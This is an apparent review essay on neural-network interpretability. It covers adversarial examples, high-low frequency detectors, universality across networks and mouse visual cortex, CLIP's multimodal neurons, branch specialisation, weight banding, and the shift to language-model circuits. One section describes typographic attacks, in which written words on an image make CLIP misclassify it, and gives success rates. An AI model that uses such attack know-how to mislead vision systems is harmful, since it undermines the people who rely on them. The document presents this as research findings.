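Image classifiers remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, and researchers still don't agree on why. Gorton and Lewis noted in 2025 that adversarial training is the main defence. It takes much more computation than ordinary training and lowers accuracy on normal images.

Attempts to achieve robustness with fewer resources have had uneven results. In adversarial distillation, a small "student" network learns to resist attacks with help from a larger, robust "teacher", which supplies a probability for each class instead of a single label. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, observe that a more robust teacher often fails to improve the student's robustness and sometimes reduces it. They trace this to a consistent set of training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly, and on which the teacher's confidence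 doesn't match what the student can represent. This is compatible with the idea that robustness uses up a network's capacity.

Models that take both images and text are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts, so an image can carry such changes into a language model. The possible consequences are wider when the model outputs free text or an action instead of one of 1,000 classes. Even plainly visible words in an image can mislead CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

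### Following a change through the network

To explain an adversarial example as a circuit, a researcher would run the network on a photograph and its altered copy, then list the neurons in each layer whose activations differ. The researcher would use the weights to trace which of these differences caused later ones. They would then restore the original activations in small groups to find which neurons must be restored for the network to answer correctly.

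Published work covers parts of this. The activation atlas explained the effect of adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale, but that change was plainly visible and worked through ordinary features. Gorton and Lewis counted the directions that an attack activated without identifying them. Stevinson and colleagues could predict which classes an attack would affect, but mostly left the layers before the last one to future work. The curve detectors would be a good next subject because they are fragile and researchers already know their main connections.

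Experiments have produced adversarial examples that come from real regularities and others that are accidents, so the question of whether they can be either is solved. It is still unclear which internal features carry a particular change in the middle layers, where the Clarity team did most of its work. Researchers studying superposition have taken up part of that question and identified a mechanism that works in toy networks and heavily compressed ones. Nobody yet knows how much of an ordinary image classifier's vulnerability it explains.

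## High-low frequency detectors and whether all networks learn the same features

Separately trained networks seem to share some fragile patterns, since adversarial examples often transfer between them. Olah and colleagues go further with their universality claim, which holds that networks also share interpretable features and the circuits that connect them. Some of the best evidence for this claim comes from neurons that researchers didn't expect to find.

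High-low frequency detectors are a stronger test than curve detectors of whether all networks learn the same features. Most people would expect a vision system to have curve detectors, but nobody had predicted high-low frequency detectors. Finding them also eased the worry that the method might only let researchers understand features they could have guessed in advance.

### Fine texture beside a smooth surface

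Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness varies across an image. Fur and printed text have high frequencies, while a clear sky or a blurred background has low ones. When the Clarity team catalogued early vision, they found fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to high frequencies on one side and low frequencies on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) examined these neurons with much the same tests used on the curve detectors.

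The synthetic images always showed this contrast, even when the optimization objective included a term that rewards variety. The photographs that most strongly activated one of the neurons often had a detailed object in focus against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head or the latticework of a microphone. But the neuron also fired where the brushed metal of a music player met its shiny screen, a change in texture within a single object. These neurons therefore respond to the change in texture, whether or not an object ends there.

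The researchers also drew patterns with fine waves on one side and coarse waves on the other, and varied the angle of the pattern and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle, as the curve detectors do.

### An edge detector for texture

A neuron could get its preferred angle in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that already prefer that angle, as a curve detector mostly does, or it could combine neurons with no preferred angle in a particular spatial arrangement. The weights from the previous layer, conv2d2, suggest that high-low frequency detectors do the second. Each detector's strongest weights come from two groups of neurons, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to smooth ones. The groups contain the same neurons for every detector, and only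 their spatial arrangement differs.

To check that the groups were real, Schubert and colleagues used a form of matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by a few simple patterns. For detector $k$, earlier neuron $c$ and relative position $(i,j)$, it gives

$$W_k[i,j,c]\approx f_c\,p_k(i,j)+s_c\,q_k(i,j)$$

The numbers $f_c$ and $s_c$ can't be negative. They give each earlier neuron's share in the fine group and the smooth group. The maps $p_k$ and $q_k$ can be positive or negative, and show where the detector wants each kind of texture. The two maps came out almost exactly opposite, so $q_k\approx-p_k$. If $F$ and $S$ are the combined activity of the two groups at each position, the detector's total is then roughly

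$$\sum_{i,j}p_k(i,j)\,\big[F(x+i,\,y+j)-S(x+i,\,y+j)\big]$$

When $p_k$ is positive on the left and negative on the right, fine texture on the left and a smooth surface on the right both raise the total. A uniform texture cancels out if the two sides of $p_k$ balance. The researchers noticed that the weights resemble the Sobel filter, a classic formula for finding edges in brightness, though here they in effect find edges in texture.

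In tests with single-frequency images, one of the two groups responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of the pattern's angle.

The account is still approximate. It leaves out the ReLUs between the layers, and the squeezing layer before mixed3a may make the two groups look neater than they would otherwise. One contributing neuron, conv2d2:181, itself responds to texture contrast, but its weights suggest that the network uses it mainly as another sign of fine texture.

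High-low frequency detectors probably help to find the outlines of objects. When a camera focuses on a bird, the leaves behind the bird are blurred. Even if the bird and the leaves are similar in colour and brightness, the fineness of the texture changes abruptly at the outline. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. One of them, 3b:345, detects vertical boundaries and takes positive input whether the fine texture is on the left or the right, which makes sense if its role is to detect that something ends there. Other neurons use negative weights from the detectors to detect that a region continues without a break.

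Boundary detectors also use edges, colour contrast and the ends of lines. The weights show that texture is one of their inputs, but removing the fifteen neurons would better test how much texture matters.

### What would prove universality

In its strongest form, universality means that all networks learn the same features and circuits, whatever their design and task. In a weaker form, only some features recur, perhaps mostly the simple ones in early layers, and researchers have to work out the rest separately for each model.

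Olah and colleagues set a demanding standard of proof. For features, researchers would have to describe several carefully and then show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. Their example of correlated but different features was a fur texture detector in one network and a dog body detector in another. Suppose fur covers 10% of all positions in a set of photographs and 80% of that fur belongs to dogs. If one neuron is on for all fur and the other for dog fur only, their correlation is 0.88, although only the first would fire for a bear.

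For circuits, researchers would have to find matching features over several layers of several models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. If $m(a)$ is the neuron in network B that matches neuron $a$ in network A, the claim is that

$$W^{A}_{a\to b}\approx W^{B}_{m(a)\to m(b)}$$

The comparison can only use the pattern of weights, not their individual sizes, because doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

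Earlier research often compared whole representations instead, for example by testing whether images with similar activations in one layer also had similar activations in another. This is weaker evidence that networks learn the same individual features. Rotating a layer's activations preserves the distances between images but mixes every neuron with the others, so two layers can match perfectly on such a test without having a single neuron in common.

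Olah and colleagues admitted that, by their own standard, they had only anecdotal evidence that networks learn the same features. They had seen two features recur across networks, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, including in simple networks they had trained from scratch.

### The one comparison of circuits

In 2021, Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. In InceptionV1, they are about 33% of the way through. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places also had some likely candidates.

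They then applied the same factorisation to the weights in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. Each time they found one fine-texture group and one smooth-texture group, with almost opposite maps. This also addresses the worry about the squeezing layer, because the groups appeared in networks without one at that point.

This comparison of circuits is small. It covers one family of neurons and one step between layers, and the researchers judged the match by looking at pictures. The result is also less surprising than it seems, because a neuron that responds to fine texture on one side and a smooth surface on the other needs inputs that distinguish the two. The comparison mainly shows that all four networks build the neuron's preferred angle in the same way, by arranging inputs that have no preferred angle. The dog-head circuit would be a harder test because it runs through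 four layers, and a network could plausibly build it in many ways.

### Mouse neurons that divide their view in two

Olah and colleagues thought the most convincing evidence would come from biology. If neuroscientists first learned of a feature from an artificial network and then found it in a brain, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

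Curve detectors couldn't play this role, because neuroscientists already knew of similar neurons in animals. Schubert and colleagues cite three studies of macaque monkeys, the earliest from 2001. One describes clusters of neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, that encode orientation, curvature and corners. These studies support a resemblance between features, but they don't show that a monkey's brain builds curves from smaller curves as InceptionV1 does.

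Evidence on the newer high-low frequency detectors came from Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), who weren't looking for them. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, they studied how much an image can change before a neuron in the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first visual area of the cortex, stops responding to it.

The mouse study used a method close to feature visualization. The researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response. They then used the network to synthesise 20 images per neuron that were as different from one another as possible but still produced at least 85% of the predicted maximum response. The next day they showed these images to the same mice. The real neurons responded at about 75% of the level that their single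 best image produced, fairly close to the prediction. Studies of InceptionV1 don't need this test on real neurons, but it is important here because the images might otherwise reveal only what the artificial network had learned.

For many neurons, the images had two parts. The neuron responded to any piece of a particular texture in one part but required a fixed pattern in the other. For about three quarters of neurons, the texture had the higher spatial frequency. The researchers then took photographs with the outlines of birds marked and replaced the birds and backgrounds with striped patterns. According to the predictive network, 99% of the neurons responded most to a piece of image containing a boundary, and 39% to a boundary where only the frequency changed. Simulations of the two classic types of neuron in this area mostly responded best to a single striped pattern with no boundary.

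Ding and colleagues noted the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors, which is impressive given that their study had a different aim. The parallel probably wasn't a complete surprise, though, since Olah and colleagues had thanked Ding's co-author Sophia Sanborn in 2020 for discussing links with neuroscience.

The match is also looser than the shared description suggests. The two groups in InceptionV1 respond to fine or smooth texture in general, but the mouse neurons' response depends on the specific texture. It fell to 74% when the researchers swapped in a texture made for another neuron, and to 55% when they replaced the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs. The evidence for the preference for boundaries also comes from the predictive network, because the researchers didn't show the striped birds to the mice.

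*Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* seems to have become more cautious between preprint and publication. The abstract of the 2025 preprint said that similar patterns strongly activate certain units in artificial networks, and suggested that universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial networks. The published abstract leaves this out, and the discussion says only that the two systems may share the feature.

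The study mainly compares features, but it also examines some wiring. The researchers used a detailed reconstruction of one mouse's visual cortex to examine 19 neurons and 570 others that receive input from them. The receiving neurons tolerated more variation in the image than the 19 did. The researchers didn't trace whether a two-part neuron gets its fine-texture input from one side and its smooth input from the other, which a comparison with InceptionV1's circuit would require. As the reconstruction becomes more complete, they expect to be able to study such questions.

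### Neurons for people and ideas

The other well-known comparison with brains concerns much more abstract features. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues used electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to record neurons that each responded to one particular person. One fired for photographs of the actor Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Neuroscientists sometimes call these neurons concept cells.

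*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes similar neurons in CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". The nearest equivalent in InceptionV1, a general person detector, responds to photographs of faces but not much to drawings or text. Other CLIP neurons respond to emotions, countries, holidays or styles of art. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image side, the researchers could interpret 76%. Another 18% had several meanings, each of which made sense, and the researchers could not yet interpret the remaining 6%.

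"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" compares published cases from human brains with neurons from CLIP, but it doesn't measure how closely the two agree over a common set of images. The researchers were wary of calling the CLIP neurons "concept neurons" and compared them to topics instead, because each also responds more weakly to related things. A neuron for Barack Obama, for example, also fires for Michelle Obama. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises by combinations of neurons, not by a neuron for each person. According to OpenAI's announcement, CLIP can also often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but the team never found a San Francisco neuron. A neuron-by-neuron comparison will miss knowledge that has no neuron of its own.

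CLIP also shows how much features depend on training data. The researchers looked at four versions of the model, and Donald Trump was the only person with a neuron in all of them. They thought that who gets a neuron depends on chance, how often a person appears in the data, and how strongly people react to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and the researchers thought data from 2016 would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well. High-low frequency detectors don't depend on the year in this way, since cameras blur backgrounds in every data set. So if universality holds, it should hold best for features that come from how images form. Features that come from culture should be shared only among similarly trained networks.

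### Written labels that fooled the model

When a neuron responds to both pictures of a thing and text associated with it, text in an image can cause the model to misclassify it. CLIP has a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the text "$$$". When the researchers wrote dollar signs over a photograph of a dog, the model classified it as a piggy bank. They called this a typographic attack and found that handwritten labels on real objects often worked too.

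To measure the effect, they wrote a word in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They counted a trial as a success if the model's first choice became the intended class.

| Text on the image | Intended class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

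Unlike the adversarial examples that fool ordinary classifiers, these changes are obvious to anyone. They require no programming or access to the model's weights, and according to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, even a six-year-old could make them.

The researchers found three of these attacks (trash, meow and the dollar signs) by searching for neurons that were sensitive to particular text. Knowing what these neurons respond to let them predict the failures before seeing them.

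### Matching neurons across models

The studies so far started from a feature that had already been described. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) instead searches for matching neurons first and then identifies what they detect. The researchers used eight vision models, including ordinary classifiers, models trained without labels, CLIP and three image generators. They ran the same images through a generator and a classifier, and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other across all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches.

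The method typically found about 50 shared concepts, including heads, hands, shirts, outlines and shading. It is striking that networks trained to draw pictures and networks trained to classify them have any neurons in common. But 50 concepts are a small part of what such networks represent. The method also compares only activations, so it is vulnerable to the fur-and-dog problem.

The generators can partly solve this problem. The researchers adjusted the generator's input until a matched neuron produced a chosen pattern of activity, then looked at the resulting pictures. For one pair that might have detected hats, the pictures showed various red things, so the shared concept was the colour red. Doing this for every match, and in more than one generator, would come closer to the standard that Olah and colleagues set for features.

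### A shrinking share in larger models

Some of the same researchers returned to the question with much larger models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted matching neurons in vision models with up to 5 billion weights and language models with up to 30 billion. They used a stricter rule, under which each neuron has to be the other's single closest match. In both kinds of model, the number of matches $R$ followed a power law in the number of neurons $x$:

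$$R=c\,x^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx0.5\text{ to }0.7$$

Because $\alpha$ is below 1, larger models share more neurons in total but a smaller fraction of them. With $\alpha=0.6$, a tenfold increase in neurons gives about four times as many matches, so the fraction that match falls to about 40% of its earlier value. Untrained networks produced few matches and no such trend, which rules out the explanation that larger networks just have more chances for accidental matches.

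The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the others stayed mixed. Dravid and colleagues explain both results with a theory based on superposition. In their theory, every network gives each of the most important features its own neuron, so those neurons match across networks. Each network mixes the less important features differently, so the neurons that represent them don't match. As a network grows, more features get their own neuron, but the number of mixed features grows faster.

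Cammarata's view that neurons are mostly readable suggests another explanation for the unmatched ones. If larger networks divide broad subjects into finer ones, two networks may divide them differently. When one network has ten curve detectors and another has fifteen, at most ten pairs can match, even if both networks represent curves equally well. The unmatched neurons would be just as readable as the others. Dravid and colleagues measured lower selectivity in the unmatched neurons, which favours their account, but a neuron that responds to a broad subject can be unselective and still have a meaning that a person can follow. Comparing descriptions of matched and unmatched neurons, written by people who don't know which are which, would help distinguish the two explanations.

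### The same question in language models

Gurnee and colleagues (2024) studied universality in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* by comparing small language models that differed only in their random starting weights. They revived the idea of a periodic table of features, and called the extent of universality a basic open question because it determines whether a detailed study of one model helps in understanding another. Comparing such similar models is an easier test than comparing models with different designs. Dravid and colleagues compared separate families of language models, such as Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, and still found matches.

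The exponents are so similar for text and images that the pattern seems to be general, not specific to vision. Dravid and colleagues used the activity of neurons shared between language models to select computer code from a mixture of text, and a model trained further on that selection did as well as one trained on text known to be code. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons that link pictures and words in language models trained on text alone, although the researchers had to connect an image model to find them.

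All of these studies compare features. Matching neurons across language models leaves the weights between them unexamined, just as it does in vision.

### The outcome

The weak form of universality is settled, because some features recur across vision models with very different designs and tasks. At least one of these features, which nobody had predicted, has a plausible counterpart in the mouse brain. The strong form looks wrong for individual neurons, since most have no clear match in another model and the share that do falls as models grow. It could still be right for directions or curved surfaces, which neuron-by-neuron matching can't detect. Researchers now also ask how far features are shared across language models.

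Circuit-level universality has hardly been tested in vision. The 2021 comparison covered one step of one circuit in four networks, and researchers then dropped the question. It would be easier to answer now because the Rosetta method can pair neurons across networks. Someone could train InceptionV1 twice, pair up the neurons in early vision, and check whether matched neurons have more similar weights than randomly paired ones.

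## Specialised branches and banded weights

Olah's 2020 list of open questions included the question of whether networks have any organisation above the level of the circuit. In April 2021 the Clarity team described two candidates in the last articles of the Circuits thread. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the work so far to an anatomy that studies only tiny veins, and raised the question of whether a network has anything like a heart or a respiratory system. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) described a pattern that fills a whole layer. The team counted equivariance, the repetition of a feature at different orientations, as a third large structure.

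If networks are organised into large divisions, researchers might be able to map those first and use the map to study the smaller parts. This would help most with networks too big to study one neuron at a time.

### A colour half and a black-and-white half

A branch is a series of layers that runs alongside others and can't use their results until they rejoin. The first known specialised branches arose because AlexNet was too large for the 3 GB of memory on one graphics processor. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who introduced AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), put half of each layer's neurons on each of two processors, which exchanged results only at certain layers.

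The first layer had 96 neurons, 48 on each processor. After training, the neurons on one processor mostly ignored colour and those on the other mostly responded to it. This happened in every run, although which processor had the colour-responsive neurons could vary.

Voss and colleagues suggested that a feedback loop causes this. If the early part of a branch happens to have slightly more colour features, the later part can most easily build more colour features, which makes colour more useful in the early part. In AlexNet's later layers they saw only dozens of small clusters and could not be confident that these were more than noise.

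### Thirty curve neurons in one branch

Specialisation is clearer where one branch is a small part of its layer, as with the 5×5 branches of InceptionV1.

| Layer | Neurons in the 5×5 branch | What Voss and colleagues found there |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 32 of 256 | All 9 neurons that distinguish colour from black and white |
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | All 30 curve-related neurons, including circles and spirals |
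| mixed4a | 48 of 512 | Apparently complex shapes and 3D geometry, but no full count |

If training placed $k$ related neurons at random in a layer of $N$, the probability that all of them would land in a branch of $b$ neurons is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{b-i}{N-i}$$

The probability is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for the colour neurons and 2 × 10⁻²³ for the curve neurons, both below the article's limits of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰. The second figure somewhat overstates the case against chance because it treats the 30 curve neurons as independently placed, when they come in families that share inputs. But even six independent families would all land in that branch by chance only about once in 16,000 tries.

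The more serious alternative explanation is window size. A 5×5 window covers more of the image than a 3×3 or 1×1 window, so it may suit curves better. Voss and colleagues replied that mixed3a and mixed3b are neighbouring layers with fairly similar features. If only window size mattered, the 5×5 branch should contain curves in mixed3a and colour detectors in mixed3b, but it doesn't in either layer. AlexNet supports their argument, since its two halves specialised even though their windows were the same size. Window size can't be the only cause of specialisation, but it may influence which features end up in which branch.

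### Branches seen through sparse autoencoders

The 2021 counts covered neurons, and features spread over several neurons might be arranged differently. Results from Gorton's autoencoder for all of mixed3b matched the counts for curves, but many other features were spread across branches. In preliminary runs on deeper layers, mixed4e looked similar, while in mixed5b only a small fraction of features were concentrated on that branch.

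*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this work to layers mixed4a through mixed4e. The examples from mixed4a fit the earlier guess about geometric shapes. From mixed4b onwards, the 5×5 branches mostly had animal features, which moved from animals in particular poses to particular species. Colour features in mixed4d were largely in the 1×1 branch.

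These are selected examples, and some of the concentration may be slight. One animal feature in mixed4c had about 40% of its norm, or length, on the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 neurons. An evenly spread feature would have 12.5% there if the share is calculated from squared lengths, but 35% if calculated from lengths.

Bozoukov also found that 5×5 branches in successive layers contain similar features and connect to each other. The feedback loop doesn't easily explain this, because InceptionV1's branches rejoin after every module. The 5×5 branches share a window size and are all small, so this result makes window size look more important than Voss and colleagues thought.

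### Divisions in a network without branches

The Clarity team found the same split between colour and black and white when they retrained AlexNet, when they divided the first layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on photographs of places. Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists who commented on the article, found it striking that the branches specialised without branch-specific rules. Many neuroscientists would expect each area of the neocortex to need its own developmental mechanism.

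Voss and colleagues suspected that branches only expose a division that undivided networks also have. To test this, they took the weights between the first two layers of an unbranched network, ignored their signs, and applied singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into a sum of simple patterns:

$$|W|=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ score the neurons in the two layers, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the $i$-th pattern. Neurons with similar scores tend to connect to the same partners. The strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the next seemed to separate neurons for fine detail from those for coarse detail.

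This suggested that a layer with more branches would also divide by fineness of detail. The team then trained a small network with four branches in its first layer. One branch specialised in fine black-and-white detail, one in medium and mostly black-and-white detail, one in medium colour and one in coarse colour. Because this result confirmed a prediction about a new network, it is better evidence than another example of the original split.

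Only separate groups of neurons would be comparable to organs, but the decomposition does not show whether the groups are separate. It finds the main direction in which connections vary, whether the neurons form two distinct groups or a smooth range from one extreme to the other.

Residual networks may also have hidden branches, since all their blocks add to a shared residual stream. In very deep networks such as ResNet-152, Voss and colleagues saw blocks specialise, so they expected the stream to be unusually polysemantic. Linsefors made a similar argument about transformers in 2026.

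### Horizontal stripes in the last layer

Ludwig Schubert found weight banding by accident and mistook it for a bug. The Clarity team made it visible by using matrix factorisation to reduce each neuron's input channels to three, which they displayed as red, green and blue. Most layers show varied patterns, but nearly every neuron in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 shows horizontal stripes. AlexNet does not show this banding.

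In the notation used earlier for a convolution, where $i$ is the horizontal offset and $j$ the vertical one, stripes mean that the weights hardly depend on $i$:

$$W_k[i,j,c]\approx B_k[j,c]$$

Such a neuron can distinguish fur above grass from grass above fur, but it treats left and right alike.

Petrov and colleagues suspected that the stripes came from global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions before the final classification and so discards where things are in the image. AlexNet has no such step, and the layer after its convolutions has separate weights for each position. To test the idea, they built a simplified network of six groups of convolutions that reliably developed stripes, then changed one thing at a time.

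| Change | Stripes in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal |
| All images rotated by 90 degrees | Vertical |
| No averaging before the final layer | None |
| Averaging along each row only | Apparently none, but clear stripes one layer earlier |

The rotation rules out a numerical fault and shows that the stripes depend on the photographs. Photographs have a consistent top and bottom, with sky usually above ground, but their left and right are mostly interchangeable.

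The last convolutional layer has 7 × 7 positions, so removing the averaging meant the final layer needed 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted its training images. Averaging along rows preserves vertical position, so if the proposed explanation is right, the stripes should no longer be needed. The team was surprised to find them one layer earlier.

They also tried rotating the images and removing the averaging in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. Both changes had the expected effect, except that VGG19 kept its bands without the averaging. Averaging clearly affects banding, but it is probably not the only cause.

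### Whether the stripes preserve position

The proposed explanation is that a network learns stripes because they preserve some information about vertical arrangement that averaging would otherwise remove. When a neuron responds to fur above grass, it raises its channel's average, so information that this arrangement occurred somewhere still reaches the final layer.

*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) supports part of this. It found that a network can still determine absolute position after global average pooling, because the position is encoded in which channels are active. The study did not connect this encoding to stripes. A direct test would be to retrain the network with the last layer's weights forced to be the same at every vertical offset, then measure how much accuracy and positional information it loses.

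No later study seems to have repeated the 2021 ablations. The closest work is *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025), in which Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues averaged all the weight grids in each layer and found that the average tends to be symmetric about its centre. This doesn't test for banding, because averaging over neurons can hide stripes that differ from one neuron to the next. The symmetry broke down in layers that shrink the image, because those layers handled the image's borders unevenly. When the researchers retrained an image-segmentation network with a known correction for this, the share of pixels whose labels stayed consistent when the image was shifted rose from 95.4% to 98.1%. Petrov and colleagues had hoped that large structures might inform network design in this way, but they had no recommendation based on banding.

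### Mapping before understanding

The two findings suggest different answers to whether researchers can study a network's anatomy before they understand its individual neurons. Anyone can see weight banding without knowing what a single neuron detects, but the branch counts relied on the catalogue of neurons in early vision. Mixed4a had no such catalogue, so there was only an impression of how its branches specialise.

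The Clarity team never tried to map a whole network, and they reported the decomposition of unbranched weights only for the first two layers, where they already knew most of the neurons. A fuller attempt would group the neurons of every layer by their connections alone, remove each group in turn to see which abilities the network loses, and only then look at individual neurons. It would also need to compare the results with those from untrained networks, because a grouping method will produce groups from almost any input.

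Some of this existed under the name "local specialisation". *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) grouped neurons by their weights or their activity, in networks ranging from small digit classifiers to ImageNet models. These groups often met its tests of specialisation more strongly than random groups did. This work comes close to the original question, but it detects that a network is divided without producing a map that anyone went on to use.

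*Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) examines why branches specialise. It describes networks whose branches have identical designs, which rules out window size as a cause, and argues that ordinary gradient descent leaves each branch inactive on most of the problem.

### Experts and modules in language models

The experts in a mixture-of-experts language model look like the modern equivalent of branches, but designers train them alongside a router, often with extra measures to make them specialise. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* points out that the branches in AlexNet specialised without a router. Specialised experts are therefore weaker evidence of a natural division than specialised branches, and inneratom-ai's clustering check suggests that much of their apparent specialisation comes from how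 the router sorts tokens.

Other researchers have looked for modules that no designer built in. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into 10, 15 or 20 modules, then had a language model summarise the texts that activated each one. An anatomy would need the same order of work, identifying the parts before describing what they do. With 10 modules, one covered algorithmic programming. With 20, it had split into several, including one for analysing and debugging code. As with sparse autoencoders, the number of parts depends on a setting that the researchers choose.

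*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) gives reason to doubt that language models are deeply divided by academic subject. Across 939,008 neurons in three language models, no neuron had more than 60% of its measured share in a single subject. Removing the neurons most associated with one subject lowered accuracy on that subject by 0.12 to 0.18 on average, and on other subjects by 0.03 to 0.08. The study calls this zero modularity, which seems too strong given that accuracy fell more on the targeted subject. The separation between languages was much clearer, since removing 2% of the neurons mainly damaged the language they were associated with. Language models may therefore have large divisions, though not necessarily the ones a person would draw.

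### Dividing the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights instead of its neurons. It aims to write the full set of weights as a sum of components, only a few of which matter for any one input. The first version stored each component as a complete set of weights, which took too much memory for large networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method that needs less memory, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a small four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

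They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each the product of two lists of numbers:

$$W\approx\sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

For every token, a second network estimates each piece's importance as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by some factor between $g_c$ and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A piece with $g_c=0$ should be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unimportant pieces. Part of the training searches for the combinations that change the output most.

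About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and processing a token required 205 of them on average. Many were easy to interpret. Pieces in the attention layers usually spanned several attention heads, the parallel units into which designers divide those layers. In branch specialisation, by contrast, the functional divisions follow the designed ones.

The decomposition is still rough. With only the important pieces active, the model predicted text about as well as the original model did after 8% to 12% of its training. A long enough search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically.

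The method of Bushnaq and colleagues gives only a partial anatomy of a network, because each piece it finds belongs to one matrix. They therefore also introduced a way to cluster pieces into larger components, but they did not tune it carefully and rarely used it, because the pieces were readable without it. They also assume that a network has parts that do different things on different inputs, so their method can't show that it does.

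### The outcome

Branch specialisation is established in the networks where the Clarity team described it. Researchers stopped studying weight banding after only partly explaining its cause. The search for larger divisions has continued in language models, but nobody has yet shown that a map of these divisions can guide the study of a network whose parts are still unknown. InceptionV1 would be a good place to try, because people have already catalogued its early vision neurons into families by hand. Researchers could group those neurons using only the weights, then check whether the groups match the families.

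## Why interpretability research moved to language models

The last articles in the Circuits thread appeared in April 2021. By December, Olah was publishing on language models with a largely different group of colleagues, and most newcomers to the field soon worked on language models too.

The move has four plausible explanations. Language models may have posed the greater risk, or polysemantic neurons may have stalled the work on deep vision layers. The few people doing most of the vision research may have left together, just as their journal closed. Small language models and shared tools may also have made the new subject easy to enter. Risk is the only one of these reasons that researchers gave in 2021. Ease of entry came too late to explain Olah's own move, but it helps explain why so many others followed.

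### From GPT-3 to transformer circuits

When Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* on March 10, 2020, all six authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation. Two months later, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which it called the most powerful language model to date (OpenAI, 2020). GPT-3 did not immediately change the vision programme. In the CVPR talk that June, Olah still named InceptionV1 as the obvious network to understand fully, and none of the open questions was about language.

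On December 29, 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". The project became Anthropic, which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Chris Olah had led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, according to the August 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*.

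Interpretability does not seem to have caused the split. Two people familiar with the matter attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, according to a May 2021 *Financial Times* report quoted in Matuschak's public notes (*Anthropic AI*).

Articles from the vision programme appeared until April 2021. In May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million to develop large-scale AI systems, and listed circuits and multimodal neurons among its team's earlier research. In July, Distill went on hiatus, and it has not resumed publishing. In the August interview, Olah said he had switched to language models "very recently", and the first paper from that work appeared on December 22.

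The decision probably came earlier. Amodei recalled years later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the company from the start and focused it on language models.

### What the first transformer paper did

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described the Circuits thread as an earlier attempt to reverse engineer vision models and said that nobody had tried anything comparable for transformers. They began with transformers that had at most two layers, compared with GPT-3's 96, and that left out MLP layers, the part containing ordinary neurons.

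What remains is attention heads, units that copy information from one token's position to another's. All the heads add their output to the residual stream, so the researchers could multiply out a one-layer model into a sum of separate paths from input to output:

$$T=\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_UW_E+\sum_h A^h\otimes\big(W_UW_{OV}^hW_E\big)$$

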